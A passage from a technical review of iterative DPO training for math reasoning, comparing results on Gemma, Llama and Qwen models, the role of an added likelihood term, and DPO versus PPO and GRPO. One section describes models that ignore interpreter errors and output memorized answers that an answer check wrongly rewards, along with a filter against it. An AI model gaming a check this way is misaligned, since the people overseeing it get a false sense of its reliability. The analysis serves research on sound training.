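|---|---|---|---|---|
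| Gemma-1.1-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Gemma-2-9B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH, compared with 6.4 and 5.1 for Gemma-1.1-7B. It also eliminated a smaller share of its initial errors (14% versus 28% on GSM8K, and 7% versus 9% on MATH). After three rounds, Gemma-1.1-7B scored roughly the same as Gemma-2-9B had at the start.

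After three rounds of each method, masked DPO beats imitation on all four models, by 2.1 to 4.7 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 3.9 on MATH. This comparison was not possible for Llama 2, where imitation ran for only one round. It puts imitation at some disadvantage, because all four models had just been fine-tuned on half a million correct solutions and had little left to gain from more. Xiong and colleagues likewise conclude only that wrong solutions make training more efficient once such fine-tuning is complete.

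Replacing DPO with KTO, a loss that trains on single solutions labeled good or bad instead of on pairs, gave results close to those of masked DPO. Accuracy reached 82.1% and 49.5% with Gemma-1.1-7B, and 86.1% and 54.5% with Gemma-2-9B. Pairing solutions therefore matters less than including wrong ones in the training data.

The amount of SFT before the first round affects the final accuracy. With one pass of SFT instead of three, Gemma-1.1-7B started at 75.1% on GSM8K and 41.1% on MATH and finished at 80.6% and 46.7%. The rounds added about as much as they did after three passes, so the model still finished lower.

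### Updating the reference model

The remaining experiments all use Gemma-1.1-7B and change one setting at a time. The scores are those at the end of training.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Reference fixed at the seed model | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| β = 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| β = 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| Samples from the current model only | 83.1 | 49.5 |
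| 12 samples per problem instead of 30 | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| 6 samples per problem instead of 30 | 82.0 | 49.2 |

Keeping the seed model as the reference in every round had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. The first round uses the seed model as the reference whether or not the reference is updated later, so both runs should have scored about 81.5% on GSM8K and 49.1% on MATH after that round. The run with the fixed reference finished below those scores, so its second and third rounds apparently reduced accuracy, even though they used new problems and solutions from newer models.

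This partly separates the effect of newer pairs from that of a newer reference model, which Pang and colleagues' experiment with doubled data did not do. For Gemma-1.1-7B, newer pairs with the old reference model brought no improvement. The opposite test, old pairs with a newer reference model, is still missing.

Xiong and colleagues explain the result by noting that a fixed reference penalizes the total distance from the seed model, whereas an updated one penalizes only the distance moved in the current round. In theory, a round multiplies the probability of each solution by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). If every round starts from the previous round's result, three rounds give exp(3r/β), the same as a single round with β a third as large. They suspect that this weaker constraint does no harm in mathematics because an answer check is more accurate than the learned rewards used in chat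 training, where earlier work had made steady progress with a fixed reference.

The theory can't be the whole explanation. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.1, even one ideal round would multiply the odds of a correct solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A fixed reference therefore allows far more improvement than the model achieved, so the cause probably lies in how training proceeds. For example, the model may already strongly favour the chosen solution relative to the old reference, which reduces the pair's weight from the start.

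Moving far from the seed model may also damage other abilities. Xiong and colleagues expect this trade-off, but they tested only on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the training problems, so their results don't measure any such damage.

### A β that wins the first round and loses the third

A smaller β lets the model move further within a round. On GSM8K, β = 0.01 produced the largest round 1 gain of the three values, as earlier work on chat models would suggest, but its final score was 81.7%, 2.2 points behind β = 0.1. It must have scored above 81.5% in round 1, since β = 0.1 reached that score, so the next two rounds together added less than 0.2 points.

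According to Xiong and colleagues, a model trained with such a low β quickly loses variety. This doesn't harm a single round, but the same model generates the solutions for the next round, and nearly identical solutions make uninformative pairs. With β = 0.5, the model kept its variety but improved too little in each round. β = 0.1 beat 0.5 by about one standard error on GSM8K and two on MATH, so the evidence against 0.5 is weaker than the evidence against the low value.

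For Gemma-1.1-7B on GSM8K, choosing β by its effect in the first round, as Pang and colleagues did, would have picked the value that did worst after the final round.

### Adding samples from the previous model

Over the three rounds, the share of correct solutions among the samples rose from 47% to 76%, so the average number of wrong solutions in 30 samples fell from about 16 to seven. The samples also became more alike. Pang and colleagues responded to a similar shortage of mistakes by raising the temperature. Xiong and colleagues kept the temperature the same and took a third of the samples from the previous round's model, which makes different mistakes.

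When they took all 30 solutions from the current model, MATH accuracy did not improve in the third round, and the final score was 1.7 points lower. That difference is more than two standard errors, while the 0.8-point loss on GSM8K is less than one. This run also had new problems in its third round, so even if new problems contributed to the late gain on MATH, they were not enough to produce it without more varied solutions.

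Taking more samples per problem helped less beyond 12. In the first round, six samples covered 60% of the problems, 12 covered 83.0% and 30 covered 92.5%. Going from six samples to 12 raised the final scores by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH. Going from 12 to 30 took two and a half times as much sampling but added only 0.4 points on GSM8K and nothing on MATH. The model almost never solved the problems that only 30 samples covered, and training on pairs from them seems to have helped little.

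### More consistent, with no wider reach

Xiong and colleagues also measured pass@k (which they call pass@n), sampling at temperature 0.7. Pang and colleagues did not report this metric. Preference training improved the score only for small n. With more than about 16 samples per problem, the trained models and their seed model did about equally well on GSM8K and MATH.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the rounds bring out knowledge from pretraining and SFT without adding any, which agrees with an earlier study of GRPO. The share of correct samples also suggests this. It rose by 29 points between the first and last rounds of sampling, while greedy accuracy rose by only 5.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on MATH over the two rounds of training in between. The two figures come from different problems, and the first round's samples included some from a less trained model, so part of the contrast is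 artificial. Still, one would expect a gap this large if training mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

On this reading, the seed model's pass@n with many samples roughly limits what further rounds can achieve. Xiong and colleagues therefore expect more from better SFT data.

### Right answers after broken code

The training problems were derived from ones the model had seen during SFT, and Xiong and colleagues noticed that it sometimes gave a memorized answer after failing to work it out. For example, the model might misspell a variable name in its code for Natalia's clips, get an error from the interpreter, ignore it and answer 72. The answer check would mark this as correct, and training would then favour solutions that ignore error messages.

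The interpreter's messages make some of these cases easy to detect. Xiong and colleagues remove a solution from the correct set if the last message before the final answer reports an error. They also drop solutions longer than 2,048 tokens, right or wrong.

The filter misses code that runs without an error but computes the wrong thing. If the program printed 144 and the model still answered 72, the solution would stay in the correct set. Xiong and colleagues suggest that another language model could check each step, or a reward model trained to grade individual steps could rank the solutions, but they tried neither. They ran no experiments without the filter, so its contribution to the final scores is unknown.

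## What the added likelihood term does, and why experiments disagree about it

Pang and colleagues call the NLL term crucial to their results with Llama 2. Xiong and colleagues left it out because it lowered the final scores of their Gemma model, and Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from it. All three groups used an answer check to pair right solutions with wrong ones, then trained on the pairs with DPO. The term affects both the model's accuracy after each round and the solutions it writes for the next.

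### The combined loss

For one preference pair, Pang and colleagues minimize

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺|

where L_DPO is the ordinary DPO loss, y⁺ is the chosen solution and |y⁺| is its length in tokens. The second part, with its minus sign, is the NLL term. It is the average negative log-probability per token of the chosen solution, and it shrinks as that solution becomes more probable. The coefficient α sets its weight. Pang and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the first round and then used 1 in all their experiments. On its own the term is the SFT loss, so the combined loss trains the model to imitate correct solutions and to prefer them to wrong ones at the same time.

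In this example, the chosen and rejected solutions each have 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100 at the start of the round, with β set to 0.1 and α to 1. The table compares this starting point with three possible outcomes of training.

| Chosen, rejected log-probability | DPO loss | NLL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100, −100 (start) | 0.693 | 1.00 | 1.693 |
| −120, −160 | 0.018 | 1.20 | 1.218 |
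| −100, −140 | 0.018 | 1.00 | 1.018 |
| −80, −120 | 0.018 | 0.80 | 0.818 |

In each of the last three rows, the gap between the two solutions has grown by 40, so the DPO loss is the same and only the NLL term differs. At a log-probability of −120, the chosen solution is almost 500 million times (e²⁰) less probable than at the start, while at −80 it is more probable by the same factor.

Because the likelihood term is divided by the solution's length, raising a solution's log-probability by 10 lowers the term by 0.1 if the solution has 100 tokens, but by only 0.025 if it has 400. Lanchantin and colleagues observed that the normalized term can favour shorter responses for this reason.

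### How a chosen solution loses probability

Write g⁺ for the gradient of log π(y⁺|x), which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise the chosen solution's log-probability fastest. Let g⁻ be the same for the rejected solution. A step of gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the parameters along

w · (g⁺ − g⁻), with w = β · σ(r⁻ − r⁺)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the implied rewards, β times the log of each solution's probability ratio to the reference model. A small step of size ε then changes the two log-probabilities by

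chosen: ε · w · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

rejected: ε · w · (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

The difference between these changes is ε · w · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, so the gap grows and the loss falls. The chosen solution still loses probability whenever g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected solution's gradient is longer.

Both conditions are common in mathematics. Right and wrong solutions to the same problem share much of their text, so their gradients overlap. The rejected gradient also tends to grow larger during training, because tokens with probability near 1 contribute almost nothing to the gradient, while improbable tokens contribute a lot. Xiong and colleagues argue that once the rejected solution is much less probable than the chosen one, the rejected gradient dominates and training turns into unlearning that solution. They think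 that sampling both solutions from the current model and using a low learning rate limit the damage, because both solutions start out fairly probable and the model stays close to where it started.

The NLL term adds ε · (α/|y⁺|) · ‖g⁺‖² to the change in the chosen solution's log-probability, which always pushes it upward. Changing β could not do this because, as Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, β only rescales each pair's contribution, while the added term changes the direction of the step.

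Within a round, the balance shifts from the DPO term to the NLL term. In the example, DPO's weight w starts at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, five times the NLL term's α/|y⁺| = 0.01. The two are equal once the gap has grown by about 22. When the gap has grown by 40, w is down to 0.0018 and the NLL term has more than five times its weight. Late in a round, the combined loss is therefore little more than SFT on the model's own correct solutions. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the same shift and warns that it raises the risk of overfitting.

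### Similar pairs and displaced probability

If the chosen solution loses probability, other responses must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this loss likelihood displacement. It occurred even when they trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-word answers. In every run, the probability of the chosen word fell by at least 0.21 at some point. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and much of it went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

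Earlier in 2024, Pal and colleagues had proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive, to address the same problem. They suspected that the cause was pairs of solutions that differ in only a few characters. The tokens before the first difference have the same context in both solutions, so their gradients cancel. After that difference, the solutions use much the same words in slightly different contexts, so lowering the probability of the rejected continuation tends to lower that of the chosen one as well.

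Razin and colleagues found a score that predicts the chosen response's loss of probability better than the number of differing characters does. To score a pair, they add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. The formula resembles the condition above, with internal vectors in place of gradients. Using chat data, they trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses.

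Pairs with a longer rejected response often had high scores. Mathematical pairs may therefore be especially prone to displacement, since Lanchantin and colleagues found that shorter solutions were more often correct at the beginning of training. But Razin and colleagues measured the score only on chat data and on requests that a model should refuse.

In the refusal experiment, plain DPO was meant to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, but it lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For most prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate further. Pairs built with an answer check never contain two correct solutions, so displacement is probably less severe in mathematics. The result still suggests choosing more distinct pairs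 as an alternative to the NLL term, which none of the three groups tried.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both chosen and rejected responses became much less probable on test data, not only on the training examples. In reasoning experiments, *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) found that late in DPO training, the implied reward of chosen responses stopped growing steadily while that of rejected responses fell drastically.

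Even so, a fall in the chosen solution's probability does not necessarily lower accuracy. The model solves as many problems as before if the probability moves to other correct solutions, but accuracy suffers if it moves to wrong solutions or gibberish.

### The term as pessimism about unseen solutions

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the added term. Their example has three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data consist of one pair, in which a was preferred to b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when b has probability zero, however the model divides the remaining probability between a and c. A model that gives a half of the time and c the other half therefore has the same DPO loss as one that always gives a. With the added term, the loss is lower for the model that always gives a.

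A finite set of pairs leaves the quality of many responses uncertain. Liu and colleagues look for the model that does best under an adversarial reward function, which fits the observed preferences but scores the model's responses as low as possible. Under some technical assumptions, the solution minimizes the DPO loss plus a weighted SFT loss, and the chosen responses can be the SFT targets. The SFT term is thus a form of pessimism, because it treats responses outside the data as probably bad.

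Their theory assumes a fixed dataset, but training in rounds adds new samples. If a kind of wrong solution is missing from the current pairs, this round's DPO loss doesn't prevent it from becoming more probable. If it does, the model will write it when generating samples for the next round, the answer check will mark it wrong, and DPO can train against it. Fresh samples can therefore correct some of the errors that the NLL term would help prevent, but only in later rounds. The term should then matter most when the model trains for a long time on one batch of samples. Pessimism can also discourage unseen solutions that are correct. Xiong and colleagues mention this as an explanation for lower accuracy with the term, even if the term makes training more stable.

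### Llama 2 70B: a large benefit in the first round

Pang and colleagues compared the two losses on the same first-round pairs. The table also gives their results for SFT on the chosen solutions and for plain DPO after that SFT. All results are greedy accuracy in percent.

| | Seed model | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | DPO with NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 73.1 |
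| MATH | 12.5 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 84.8 |

Adding the likelihood term raises the score by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. Both gains are more than six standard errors, even if one treats the scores with and without the term as independent. The gain on ARC-Challenge is 2.0 points, or about 1.3 standard errors by the same calculation, which could be noise.

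Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before DPO does not replace the likelihood term. DPO without the term lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 65.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 16.8% to 10.5% on MATH. With the term, the model reached 73.1% on GSM8K whether or not it was fine-tuned first.

The gain from the combined loss is roughly the sum of the gains from SFT alone and DPO alone. On GSM8K, SFT adds 9.6 points and DPO adds 6.2, for a sum of 15.8, while the combined loss adds 17.5. On MATH, the sum is 4.2 and the combined loss adds 5.2. On ARC-Challenge, both are 7.0. Much of the likelihood term's benefit for this seed model may therefore be the ordinary benefit of imitating correct solutions, which lasts only if imitation continues during DPO.

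Pang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the term stops the chosen solutions from losing probability. On GSM8K, the log-probability of these solutions fell during plain DPO, especially after SFT, and rose with the term. But this doesn't explain the results on all three datasets. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions gained slightly in probability on MATH but accuracy did not improve, while on GSM8K they lost probability and accuracy rose by 6.2 points.

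All these comparisons stop after one round, so they don't show whether the term was still helping in rounds 2 to 4. Pang and colleagues describe searching for the best α and β but don't mention a separate search for plain DPO. A lower learning rate might have made plain DPO more stable and narrowed the difference.

### Gemma: harm after thorough fine-tuning, benefit after very little

Xiong and colleagues tested the term on Gemma-1.1-7B from two starting points: their usual seed model, after three passes of SFT, and a model with only 100 steps of SFT, just enough to learn to use Python. Each cell shows the GSM8K score, then the MATH score.

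| Seed model | Before | Rounds | DPO | DPO with NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes of SFT | 77.5 / 46.1 | 3 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 81.7 / 49.5 |
| 100 steps of SFT | 50.8 / 23.7 | 1 | 57.8 / 27.9 | 61.0 / 30.1 |

Adding the term lowered the thoroughly trained model's scores by 2.2 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH, but raised the barely trained model's scores by 3.2 and 2.2. Assuming the scores are independent, only the barely trained model's gain on MATH exceeds two standard errors. The evidence that the term affects the two models differently is stronger, because its effects differ by 5.4 points on GSM8K and 3.9 on MATH, more than two standard errors on each test. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the term helps when the seed model substantially underfits the task, as Llama-2-70B-Chat did without any prior training on these problems.

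This agrees with the sums for Llama 2. Three rounds of pure imitation raised the thoroughly trained Gemma's GSM8K score by only 1.7 points, while one round raised Llama 2's by 9.6, so the likelihood term, which is itself imitation, could improve Gemma only slightly.

The paper doesn't explain why the term did harm, but the timing is a clue. The best model trained with the term came after the second round, while plain DPO scored highest after the third. After two rounds, plain DPO stood at 82.5% and 49.7%. If "best" refers to these two tests, the run with the term was at most 0.8 and 0.2 points behind at that stage, well within the noise. Most of the final deficit arose because the third round added nothing when the term was included.

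Two other Gemma runs, one with β at 0.01 and one that sampled only from the current model, stalled in a similar way. Xiong and colleagues attribute both stalls to a loss of variety in the samples, and they believe the NLL term contributes to the same loss.

They give log-probabilities from 200 steps into the third round as evidence. With the term, chosen solutions averaged −126 and rejected ones −222. Without it, they averaged −166 and −350. The run with the term was therefore less accurate even though its chosen solutions were more probable. This is consistent with a model that concentrates on a few ways of solving each problem, but the evidence is indirect. Each run generated its own solutions, and without the values from the start of the round, one can't tell how much of the difference arose during it. A count of distinct solutions per problem would be a better test.

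Using only one pair per problem may worsen the loss of variety, because the likelihood term then trains the model toward a single way of solving each problem. In the Llama 2 experiment, the ten pairs per problem often included several different correct solutions.

The two Gemma tests also ran for different numbers of rounds. The term hurt the thoroughly trained model mainly in round 3, but the barely trained model had only one round with it. Two more rounds might have turned that model's gain into a loss as well.

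### Llama 3.1 8B: no effect with frequent new samples

Lanchantin and colleagues added the term, with a coefficient of 1, to DPO runs that generated new solutions much more often than once per pass through the data, either after every training step or at fixed intervals of at most 100 steps. The term improved neither accuracy on held-out problems nor entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Their explanation is that the chosen solutions lost little probability in these runs, so the term had little to correct.

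They also ran DPO on samples from the seed model without refreshing them, and accuracy rose much less. The problem the likelihood term addresses should be worst in that run, but they don't report a version with the term added.

### Does the starting model or the age of the samples decide?

The results may differ because the likelihood term helps only when the seed model still has much to learn by imitation or when training continues for a long time on old samples. Otherwise, the term may only speed up the loss of variety. The table lists the conditions that differed between the studies.

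| | Pang and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues | Lanchantin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 70B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Steps before new samples | up to 5,000 | usually 150–600 | 1–100 |
| Pairs per step | 16 | 32 | up to 64 |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Python interpreter | no | yes | no |
| Effect of the term | large benefit | harm or benefit, depending on SFT | none |

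Pang and colleagues trained on up to 80,000 pairs before generating new solutions, Xiong and colleagues on roughly 5,000 to 19,000, and Lanchantin and colleagues on 6,400 at most. The added likelihood term helped most where the samples were oldest, as the pessimism argument predicts. But age can't be the only cause, because Xiong and colleagues got opposite results from two versions of one model under the same kind of sampling.

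The seed model can't be the only cause either. Llama 3.1 8B had plenty of room to improve, since training raised its MATH-500 score by more than ten points, but adding the likelihood term didn't help. Perhaps imitating correct solutions could not have produced that gain, but Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this by running SFT on the model's own correct solutions.

Results from *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) also suggest that starting from a seed model with extensive SFT doesn't make plain DPO safe. Plain DPO on mathematical solutions barely changed a fine-tuned DeepSeekMath model, which went from 86.4% to 87.3% on one of the two tests. On the same test, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B fell from 78.5% to 62.3%, and a fine-tuned Qwen2 7B collapsed from 88.3% to 27.3%. The competing methods in that study score individual steps, so its results don't show whether an NLL term would have prevented the collapse.

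Differences in learning rate complicate comparisons between these experiments. Xiong and colleagues saw Gemma's reasoning collapse at 10⁻⁶, but Lanchantin and colleagues used the same rate without any large fall in the chosen solutions' probability. Fresh samples may explain the difference. However, Lanchantin and colleagues also raised Adam's epsilon, an optimizer constant, which makes updates smaller when gradients are weak, so the models may have trained at different speeds despite the same nominal rate.

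The evidence that the likelihood term reduces variety is weaker than the evidence about the seed model. When Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed their samples during training, entropy fell sharply even without the term, so the term isn't necessary for variety to fall. They report that adding it brought no improvement, which is compatible with the term reducing variety slightly faster or having no effect.

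The evidence is strongest for the seed model's influence, because Xiong and colleagues varied the amount of SFT within one study. The influence of old samples is plausible but rests on comparing studies that differ in almost everything else. An explanation with two conditions can also easily be made to fit so few experiments. A better test would train one seed model with and without the term, at several refresh intervals, for at least three rounds, since the harm to Gemma did not show clearly before then.

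### Llama 3 and other uses

Meta has also used the term in production training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of post-training, each with SFT followed by DPO, with an NLL term added to the DPO loss at a coefficient of 0.2. Meta added the term to stabilize training, preserve the desired response format and keep the chosen responses from losing probability. Most of that training concerned general assistance rather than mathematics, and the report gives no scores for a run without the term. The test by Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been trained with the term, so adding it again may have had less effect.

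Other developers have adopted the term without testing whether they need it. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which trains a model to grade other models' responses, tried coefficients of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1, but did not try zero. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025), which trains models on judgments of their reasoning, also adds an SFT loss to stabilize DPO.

Liu and colleagues compared plain DPO with a version that adds the likelihood term, using a coefficient of 0.2. Their version did as well as plain DPO or better on tests of mathematics (including GSM8K), science questions and programming. However, they trained for a fixed two passes over the data and did not generate new solutions in between.

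DPO-Positive might avoid the trade-off seen with Gemma. Its penalty applies only while the chosen solution is less probable than under the reference model. The NLL term keeps pushing the probability up even after it has recovered to that level, when the DPO part of the loss has almost no weight left. DPO-Positive's penalty could prevent the fall in probability with less pressure toward a single solution, but none of the three groups tried it over several rounds.

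## Qwen2.5 models over three and six rounds, compared with reinforcement learning

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models start out far better at mathematics than Llama 2. In early 2025, two teams ran iterative DPO on them to see whether it could match reinforcement learning with less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently shown with its R1-Zero model how much reinforcement learning with an answer check could achieve. A March 2025 paper by Tu and colleagues describes one run of three rounds and another of six. The runs used different seed models and ways of choosing pairs, so their scores don't form a single series.

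### Three rounds with a judge that is retrained each time

The three-round run started from Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with about 7 billion parameters. Tu and colleagues selected the preference pairs with a process reward model, a trained model that scores the individual steps of a solution. They retrained it in every round on labels from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general-purpose model. The Qwen model's mistakes change as it improves, and a reward model trained only on the old mistakes may miss the new ones.

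The table gives accuracy in percent on four tests. Gaokao contains questions from China's university entrance examination, and Minerva-Math contains 272 university-level problems in science and mathematics. The last two columns are simple averages of the scores.

| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Gaokao | Minerva-Math | Average | Average without Minerva-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 64.2 | 86.4 | 55.6 | 20.6 | 56.7 | 68.7 |
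| Round 1 | 71.8 | 90.8 | 61.6 | 26.5 | 62.7 | 74.7 |
| Round 2 | 73.0 | 90.9 | 63.4 | 28.7 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Round 3 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 62.6 | 34.2 | 65.8 | 76.4 |

The average rises by 6.0 points in the first round, 1.3 in the second and 1.8 in the third. The third gain is larger than the second only because scores on Minerva-Math rise by 5.5 points in that round. Without that test, the average gains are 6.0, 1.0 and 0.6 points, shrinking each round as they do for Llama 2.

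The jump on Minerva-Math is 15 problems, which is just under two standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb, so it could be luck. Over the second and third rounds together, the gain on this test is 7.7 points, or 21 problems, which is less likely to be luck. On GSM8K the two rounds add 0.7 points, well within the noise. On MATH-500 they add 3.2 points, about one and a half standard errors.

On MATH-500, accuracy with majority voting over 64 samples per problem stayed near 81% from the first round on, while accuracy without voting kept rising slightly. The later rounds made the model more likely to give its majority answer on the first attempt, but did not make that answer correct more often.

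### Answer labels against learned judges

Retraining a judge in every round and labeling its training data with a large model both take a lot of work. Tu and colleagues tested over a single round whether a learned judge produces better preference pairs than an answer check. Training on pairs labeled by the answer check gave a score of 63.0, and training on pairs from several learned judges gave scores between 62.2 and 64.0. The answer check's score falls in the middle of that range, which is too narrow to rank the judges.

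The judges did no better than an answer check, although a judge that reads the steps should catch some of the badly reasoned solutions that the check lets through. Either such solutions were too rare to matter over one round, or the judges' own mistakes cancelled the benefit of catching them. Small labeling errors could also build up over several rounds, which a one-round test can't detect.

The seed model mattered far more than the source of the labels. Tu and colleagues found that a round of DPO helps strong base models most and that Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing. Lanchantin and colleagues, however, clearly improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

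### Six rounds and a rising temperature

For the longer run, Tu and colleagues dropped the judge and used only an answer check on 8,000 problems. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model with extensive additional training on mathematical text. Accuracy had nearly converged after three rounds, so they tried to improve it further by raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and later to 1.2.

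Temperature T changes the probability p of each possible next token into a value proportional to

p^(1/T)

If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10% at some point in a solution, it picks the second token 4% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, 10% at 1.0 and 14% at 1.2. In a solution with ten such points, the chance of picking the less likely token at least once is 35%, 65% and 77%, respectively.

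More variety yields more preference pairs. If the model solves a problem with probability q, the chance that n samples include both a right and a wrong solution is

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

With eight samples and q = 0.97, this chance is 22%. If a higher temperature lowers q to 0.90, the chance rises to 57%. So a small loss of accuracy during sampling can more than double the number of nearly mastered problems that still contribute to training. A higher temperature may also produce a first correct solution to a problem that the model almost never solves, because the samples cover more approaches.

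As with Llama 2, the extra pairs may be less useful than the earlier ones, because many of their mistakes may be rare in the model's normal use.

Tu and colleagues started at a lower temperature than Pang and colleagues (0.8) or Xiong and colleagues (1.0). This left more room to raise it, but may also have caused the early convergence they wanted to fix. Comparing their schedule with six rounds at a constant 0.7 and six at a constant 1.0 would show whether the increase has any benefit beyond making up for the low starting temperature.

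### How PPO and GRPO train a model

Tu and colleagues compare the result of the six rounds with reinforcement learning. In that approach, the model writes solutions to a batch of problems, a reward function scores them, and training takes one or a few steps before the model writes new ones. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are the usual algorithms. Both maximize an average, over the tokens of the sampled solutions, of

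min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where r is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the sample. The advantage A says how much better or worse the solution turned out than expected. A positive advantage makes the solution's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. The clip function limits r to a narrow band. With ε = 0.2, once a token in a good solution has become 20% more probable, raising it further brings no reward. This keeps the model from moving too far on the evidence of one batch.

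The two algorithms differ in how they obtain the advantage. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward from a partly written solution, and compares the actual result with the prediction. GRPO needs no critic. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem and computes

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two solutions in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If seven are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of only 0.38, while the wrong one has −2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem provides no training signal. GRPO, like DPO, therefore runs short of useful problems.

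DPO and GRPO are more alike than they look from their formulas. In a group of one right and one wrong solution, the advantages are +1 and −1. If GRPO doesn't divide by a solution's length, its first step therefore raises the log-probability of the right solution and lowers that of the wrong one with equal weight, and the first DPO step moves in the same direction. After that, DPO keeps using the pair and reduces its weight as the gap between the solutions grows, while GRPO soon discards both solutions and samples new ones.

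DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning and takes less compute because it separates sampling from training. The model can generate all solutions for a round at once, then train without a critic or further sampling. Reinforcement learning has to alternate between sampling and training throughout the run, but it always trains on recent samples.

### Final scores of DPO and reinforcement learning

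After six rounds, Tu and colleagues' model averaged 48.2% over five tests: MATH-500, Minerva-Math, AIME 2024, AMC and OlympiadBench. Two models trained with reinforcement learning averaged 47.7% and 48.8%. Tu and colleagues conclude that DPO matches reinforcement learning with far less computation.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had reached a less favourable result a month earlier. Xiong, who had led the work on Gemma, co-led this project. The team also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used only a rule-based reward. For each problem, they paired the highest-reward solution with the lowest-reward one. The problems came from the MATH training set and Numina-Math, a large public collection.

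They also trained models with PPO and with RAFT, which imitates only the correct solutions. In a further run, they fine-tuned the base model on worked solutions as a warm-up before starting DPO. The model card of RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, as the project is called, lists these scores:

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC | Minerva-Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 30.2 |
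| RAFT | 20.0 | 77.6 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 51.8 |
| SFT warm-up only | 20.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 44.4 |
| SFT warm-up, then DPO | 30.0 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 48.4 | 51.8 |

PPO beats iterative DPO by 4.8 points on average when both start from the base model. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and counts for a fifth of the average, so each problem moves the average by two thirds of a point. PPO solved 13 and DPO solved eight, a difference that accounts for 3.3 of the 4.8 points. On the other four tests, the average gap is 1.9 points.

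Such averages are imprecise. At these scores, the standard error is about 8 points on AIME 2024 and nearly as much on the AMC test, which has 40 problems, so its scores move in steps of 2.5 points. The standard error is about 3 points on Minerva-Math and 2 on MATH-500. Together, these four benchmarks give the average a standard error of 2.3 points, not counting any error from OlympiadBench. The differences of about half a point that Tu and colleagues report between DPO and reinforcement learning are therefore not evidence that either is better. PPO's lead in the other study is about two standard errors by Wang's rule, which is enough to suspect a real advantage but not to determine its size.

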